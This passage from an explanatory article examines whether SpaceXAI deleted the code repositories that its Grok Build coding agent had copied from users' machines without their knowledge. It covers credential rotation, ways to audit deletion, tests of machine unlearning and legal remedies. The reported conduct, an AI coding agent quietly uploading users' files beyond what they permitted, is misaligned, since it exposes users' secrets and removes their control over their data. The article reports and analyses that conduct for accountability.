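CyberInsider added after the statement that the company had not said whether the retained data included Git history or credentials.

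The missing version numbers matter most to early users. Someone who tried Grok Build for a few days in May cannot tell whether it copied their project. The storage time matters because a short limit would have removed many of the early uploads before Musk wrote his post, while unlimited storage would have left two months of uploads available to anyone with access.

The part of xAI's privacy policy that Stanford CRFM quotes allows the company to disclose data to contractors and related companies. This does not show that any of them received repositories, but a full account of the deletion would have to cover them too.

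SpaceXAI could probably have answered much of this from its own records before it deleted anything. A listing of the bucket would show how many files it held and when they arrived. Access logs could show who had opened them, if the company had turned on detailed enough logging. Deleting the records along with the files would make the answers harder to recover, so a careful company would make an inventory and tell the people affected before deleting the data. SpaceXAI has not said whether it made an inventory.

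### Why exposed credentials still need replacing

If somebody copied the developer's payment key on the day it arrived, deleting the bundle a week later would not stop them from using the key. Cancelling the key makes every copy useless, including any in backups, on laptops or in a model. The developer can do this without waiting for SpaceXAI.

The Hacker News advises replacing any credential that the agent read or that appeared in a tracked file or anywhere in the Git history. The developer in the example would therefore have to search her old commits as well as her current files. She should create a new key, switch her software over to it and then disable the old one. People sometimes forget the last step, and many services let both keys work at once. She should also check the payment service's records for any use of the old key that she does not recognise. Erasing the March commit from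 her own Git history would be good practice, but it would not change the copy that Grok Build had already uploaded.

People who ran the program in their home directory may have more to do. Someone with an exposed SSH key has to remove the matching public key from every server that accepts it. An exposed password manager database takes longer to deal with, because the uploaded copy still opens with the old master password even after the owner sets a new one. The owner has to change the passwords stored in it, starting with those for email and bank accounts.

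Proprietary code, customer records and family photographs cannot be cancelled and replaced the way a key can, so their owners' protection depends on whether SpaceXAI found and deleted every copy.

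## How outsiders could check that the data is gone

SpaceXAI said on 15 July that it was deleting the code it had kept. By 5 December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that it had finished. cereblab's note of 14 July called the deletion unconfirmed, and the note was still there when the page was last active, on 14 August. There was also no public sign of a notice to the people whose repositories the company had copied, an auditor's report, or a lawsuit or official inquiry specifically about the uploads.

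Some of these things could exist without the public knowing. Regulators often investigate in private, small lawsuits attract little press, and SpaceXAI may have written to business customers who did not publish the letter. The lack of public confirmation is more surprising, because the company would benefit from announcing that it had kept Musk's promise. It may be waiting for Google's backups to expire, or its lawyers may have advised it to say nothing.

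### Other cases involving Grok and private data

Several other cases could be mistaken for action over the uploads. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an investigation of Grok in February 2026 over sexualised images, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). The plaintiffs in Skaggs v. X.AI, a proposed class action in California, accuse the company of sharing users' chatbot conversations with Google, Meta and TikTok. They filed it on 14 May, the day xAI announced Grok Build and two months before cereblab's discovery, according to *Grok Lawsuit Alleges Chatbot Secretly Shares User Conversations With Google, Meta, TikTok*.

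That may be the California privacy litigation that SpaceX listed in its first quarterly report. *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) reports that the company had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs. The sum covers several kinds of dispute, so it is not an estimate of what the uploads might cost.

A second leak under the name Grok Build occurred in November. The security company Claroc tested 43,551 web addresses of apps that people had made with Grok, according to ifeng's *Grok Build被曝数据暴露* (2026). Of the 37,571 still online, 35,578 opened without a login. Most were harmless games and calculators, but Claroc estimated that 650 to 800 contained private data, including patients' test results and staff passwords. Dent (2026), in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, blames a flaw in the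 tool. SpaceXAI replied that apps stay private until their creators share them.

The November leak involved apps that users had published, not repositories that the command-line program had secretly copied, so it does not show that any of the July data survived.

### Why recording the traffic is not enough

cereblab could prove the upload because the data had to leave a computer that the researcher controlled. Deletion happens inside the company's systems, and nothing about it has to cross the user's connection. A user who records Grok Build's traffic today would see the same thing whether SpaceXAI had erased last summer's bundles or moved them to another bucket.

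Claroc had an easier task in November because the apps were on the public web, where anyone who knew an app's address could open it and check later whether the company had taken it down. ifeng reports that 24 apps made by employees of SpaceXAI and X disappeared after Claroc reported the problem, though a page that no longer opens may still exist on the company's servers. The July bundles went to a bucket that, as far as anyone knows, was never open to the public, so outsiders have no page to test.

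The `batch_exists` request, which Grok Build used to check whether the server already had a file, may offer a partial test. A user with an old file could, with the company's permission, send the same request now. If the server still listed the file, the user would have good reason to think a copy survived, provided that nobody else had uploaded an identical one. A negative answer would be much weaker evidence that the file was gone, because the company might have removed it from the list but kept the file, or switched the service off. Nobody has published a test of this kind.

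### What the research on proof of deletion offers

Proving that a company does not have a file is much harder than proving that it does. Suppose a developer still has an exact copy of the bundle that Grok Build uploaded. She chooses a new random number and asks SpaceXAI to put it in front of the bundle and send her the hash of the result. The company can give the right answer only if it can still read the bundle. If it gives a wrong answer, it may have deleted the bundle, or it may be pretending that it has.

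*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik, 2010) describes a way around this problem for small devices. A checker sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory, then asks for a value that the device can calculate only if it has stored all of that data. A device that passes must have overwritten its old contents. This works only if the checker knows how much memory the device has and can stop it from getting help from another computer. The method would not work on SpaceXAI's cloud account, because the company can rent more storage whenever it likes.

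Quantum physics allows a stronger proof. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2020), by Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam, describes a way to send an encrypted message as quantum states. The recipient can later prove that it has given up the ability to read the message, even if it obtains the key afterwards. The proof works because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Grok Build sent ordinary files, which any recipient can copy without leaving a trace.

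Sanjam Garg, Shafi Goldwasser and Prashant Vasudevan propose a demanding standard for deletion in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020). After a company deletes a person's data, its records and its dealings with others should look as they would if the person had never given it anything. SpaceXAI would fail this standard if it emptied the bucket but left behind a list of a user's file names. But an outsider still needs access to the company's systems, or trust in somebody who has it, to check whether the standard has been met.

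### Statements, notices and replies to users

The simplest evidence would be a dated statement from SpaceXAI that the deletion was complete. Unlike "we are deleting", this would be a definite claim that a later leak or lawsuit could disprove. It would be more useful if it covered old versions, backups, staff copies and any training data, and gave the number of files deleted. A short post repeating that everything was gone would add little to Musk's promise.

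Individual notices would help people more directly. A notice could list the repositories the company had received from a developer, with the dates it received and deleted each one. She could compare the dates with her own logs and replace any exposed keys. If the notice left out a repository that her logs showed as uploaded, she would have found an error in the company's records.

A deletion notice can also be wrong because the company deleted one copy of the data but kept another. In a 2023 case against Amazon, the US government alleged that when parents asked the company to delete their children's Alexa voice recordings, it failed to delete the written transcripts from all its databases. SpaceXAI could make a similar mistake by deleting a repository but keeping a session log that contains some of its code.

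Users can also ask the company what it holds. A request would have been most useful in mid-July, when the repositories were probably still there. A reply in December that the company has nothing could mean that the deletion worked or that the employee who answered did not know where to look. If the company sent back part of an old repository, that would be clear evidence that the deletion was incomplete.

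### Logs, encryption keys and an independent auditor

Google Cloud can record what its customers do with their files, but the most useful records are optional. By default, Google logs administrative actions, such as deleting a whole bucket, and keeps those entries for 400 days. If SpaceXAI deleted the bucket on 15 July 2026, the entry should last until 19 August 2027. Google records the reading or deletion of individual files in a separate log, which the customer has to switch on, and normally keeps those entries for only 30 days. If SpaceXAI used the default settings and emptied the bucket file by file, there may be no detailed record of the deletion.

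If the detailed log was on, an auditor could use it to find employees who had downloaded repositories. The log would not show what happened to those copies afterward, so the auditor would have to ask the employees. The auditor would also need to read the log directly from Google's system. A screenshot would be weak evidence because the company could choose which entries to show.

Destroying an encryption key can make many files unreadable at once. Dan Boneh and Richard Lipton proposed the idea in *A Revocable Backup System* (1996) for backup tapes that were too scattered to erase one by one. The owner encrypts the backups, keeps the key elsewhere and destroys it when the data must be deleted. On Google Cloud, a customer can manage the key for a storage bucket and schedule the key's destruction. By default, the customer then has 30 days to cancel.

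This would be strong evidence if SpaceXAI had used its own key for the bucket from the beginning. The company could show an auditor that the key was gone, and every copy still encrypted with it, including those in backups, would be unreadable. Destroying the key would not affect a repository that an engineer had already downloaded, because the storage service decrypts a file before sending it. It is unknown which kind of key SpaceXAI used.

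An independent auditor could use cereblab's two recovered bundles as test cases, because the analysis gives their hashes and the sizes of the requests that carried them. The auditor could look for each bundle's arrival in the company's records, find the command that deleted it, and check for older versions and copies in other buckets. A larger sample, from users who volunteered their logs, would show whether the company had deleted ordinary users' repositories as carefully as those of a well-known critic.

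If the auditor could not find a record of a bundle arriving, failing to find it in the bucket would mean little, since the auditor might be looking in the wrong place. For the same reason, the auditor should choose which systems to search rather than rely on a list from SpaceXAI. A good audit would make a large surviving collection unlikely, but it could not rule out a copy on a private drive that nobody mentioned.

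An outside firm that witnesses a deletion can confirm only that the disks in front of it were destroyed, so it can miss disks that the company has overlooked. This happened with data from Google's Street View cars, which had collected fragments of people's internet traffic from unprotected Wi-Fi networks. In 2010 Google promised several regulators that it would delete the data, and in Ireland it had an outside security firm witness the destruction. Two years later, Google admitted that it still had some of the data from Ireland, Britain and other countries, and apologised for the error.

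### Passwords that raise an alarm

Outsiders can sometimes detect a surviving copy by planting a canary credential, a working key that gives access to nothing valuable but alerts its owner when somebody tries it. If a developer had put one in a repository before Grok Build uploaded the repository, and had stored the key nowhere else, an alert in December would be strong evidence that somebody had obtained a copy. The alert would not show whether that person had taken the copy from SpaceXAI's bucket before or after the deletion.

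cereblab's canaries cannot do this, because they were made-up strings and no service would send an alert if somebody used them. A developer who plants a working canary now can test what happens to future uploads but not to those of last summer.

The absence of alerts from a canary key is almost no evidence that the data was deleted. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that a copy survives, and that anyone holding a copy has a 1% chance of trying the key within six months. Six months without an alert would lower the 30% only to about 29.8%. An engineer who kept a repository to study a bug would have no reason to try a key found in it. A thief might try the key, but might also sell the code and ignore the key.

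### Testing whether a model has forgotten

If SpaceXAI did train a model on the repositories, which nobody has shown, that model would need separate tests. Researchers have developed ways to look for traces of particular data in a model. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues put random canary sequences into training data and then measured how likely the model found them compared with similar sequences it had never seen. They call the result exposure:

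exposure = log₂(number of possible sequences) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A canary with nine random digits has a billion possible values. If the model rates the true number as the most likely, its rank is 1 and its exposure is about 30. If the number comes halfway down the list, its exposure is 1, about what one would expect from a model that wasn't trained on it. High exposure is good evidence that the canary was in the training data, but low exposure could mean either that it wasn't there or that the model didn't memorise it.

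The test would now be difficult to run on cereblab's strings, because the analysis prints them in full on a public web page. A future Grok model could learn them from that page even if SpaceXAI never trained on the uploaded repository. An unpublished random string in a developer's old project would work better. The developer would also need to see the probabilities the model assigns to text, since asking it to repeat the string is a much less sensitive check.

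David Sommer and colleagues designed a test for a group of users in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020). Each participant hides a pattern in their data that teaches the model an unusual response. After asking the company to remove the data, the participants test whether the patterns still produce those responses. If they do so more often than chance would explain, the company probably has not removed the data's influence on the model. The test would not work for ordinary repositories uploaded last summer, because participants have to plant the patterns before training.

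Later work suggests that a dishonest company could pass such tests. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Anvith Thudi and colleagues, 2022) shows that training on different sets of data can produce practically the same model. A company could therefore present a training record that leaves out a user's file and still accounts for the finished model. The paper concludes that an auditor has to check how the company removed the data, because examining the model alone cannot establish that it did. *Verification of Machine Unlearning Is Fragile* (Binchi Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that let a company pass the usual checks while keeping what the model learned from the data.

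In SpaceXAI's case, an auditor would learn more from the records of what went into its training sets, because if the repositories were never included, nothing needs to be removed from the model.

### What European law can require

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person. A code repository nearly always contains some, because Git records a name and email address with each commit. Test files may also hold customer records. Most source code is not itself personal data, even if a company keeps it secret.

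Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a developer in Berlin could ask SpaceXAI whether it held personal data about her and request a copy. The company normally has one month to answer, and can take two more for a complicated request. She might receive the commit records with her name on them, but she would not necessarily be entitled to the rest of the code. Article 17 lets her demand erasure in some cases, such as when the company no longer needs the data or had no lawful basis for collecting it. The company can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim.

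The GDPR also requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they follow its rules. This puts the burden of proof on the companies, which hold the evidence, but they have to prove it to regulators, not to the public. A data protection authority can order a company to hand over information and can inspect its equipment, so it could examine logs that no user will ever see if it decided the case was worth the effort.

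Whether SpaceXAI had to report a breach is less clear. A company must generally tell the regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and must tell the people affected if the risk is high. The law defines a breach as a failure of security that leads to loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of data. SpaceXAI could argue that its security did not fail, because the program worked as its engineers intended. A regulator might accept that and still find that the company had collected the data unlawfully or had failed to tell people about it.

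The duty to report a breach may fall more clearly on some of Grok Build's users. Suppose a clinic's programmer ran the tool on a repository that contained patients' records. From the clinic's point of view, those records went to an outside company without its permission. The clinic might have to report the breach, and would then need SpaceXAI to tell it exactly which records had arrived and who had opened them.

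For code without personal data, a company would have to rely on copyright, trade secret law or its contract with SpaceXAI. None of these gives it a simple right to ask what SpaceXAI holds and receive an answer within a month.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the courts

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. A false promise to delete data can count as deception if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove intent, so an honest mistake would not necessarily protect SpaceXAI if it announced that everything was gone while a second bucket remained.

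The closest precedent is the FTC's 2021 order against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC said the company had promised to delete the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts but had kept them. The order required Everalbum to delete those files and facial recognition models it had developed from users' photos, and to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury. In 2022, a settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy data it had improperly collected from children and any algorithms built with that data.

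A sworn statement is still the company's own word, but the person who signs it can be prosecuted for lying. A sensible executive would ask the engineers for proof before signing. Breaking an FTC order can also lead to large fines, whereas the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception alone.

The FTC had grounds to say that Everalbum had broken its promise, but there is no public evidence that SpaceXAI has broken its own. The FTC can demand documents to find out, but users cannot force it to do so or sue under the FTC Act themselves.

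They could sue under other laws, and a lawsuit might give them the best access. Their lawyers could question engineers under oath and ask the court to let an expert examine the storage records. But reaching that stage is hard, because a plaintiff in federal court has to show a concrete injury, and a developer whose exposed key nobody has used may struggle to do so. Someone who paid for an emergency security review would have a stronger case.

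The company's terms are a further obstacle. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 12 October, send consumers' disputes to courts in two Texas counties, unless the law of the consumer's country prohibits this. They also waive users' right to bring class actions, as far as the law allows. People who used Grok Build in June accepted an earlier version, so a court would have to decide which terms applied. If each user has to sue alone, few will spend thousands of dollars to find out what happened to one repository.

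### How far to trust the company

SpaceXAI has good reasons to keep its promise. The repositories contain other people's secrets, so the company would be to blame if hackers stole them. Musk made the promise in public, and a former employee or a court case could expose a lie. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows that its stock is listed on Nasdaq, and a listed company can face claims from shareholders as well as customers if it misleads investors about something important. SpaceX also knows that it can lose access to whole markets, because The Star reports that it told investors this had happened before.

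Business customers give SpaceXAI another reason to delete the code. Companies will not let a coding agent into their systems if they expect its maker to keep their code after promising to delete it. The old repositories are probably worth less to SpaceXAI than the customers it would lose by keeping them.

Critics can accept all this and still want proof, because SpaceX has been looking for more training data. *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has discussed buying failed startups' customer records to train Grok. Staff at Cursor, which SpaceX was then acquiring, also investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for AI training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. The investigation doesn't prove that anything went wrong,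 and it is reassuring that employees asked, but it suggests that even people inside the company can find it difficult to keep data out of training sets.

The better argument for an audit is that even an honest company can miss data it means to delete. Google had strong reasons to delete the Street View data and told regulators it would, but still missed some of it. SpaceXAI's storage was complicated enough that it could easily have missed something too.

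Axios's list of open questions on 14 July included how customers could verify the deletion, and SpaceXAI has not publicly offered them a way to do it. The company could publish the number of files it deleted and the dates they covered, and let an outside auditor check the work, without revealing anyone's code. If the deletion went to plan, Google's last backups should expire in January or February 2027, which would be a sensible time to publish the result.
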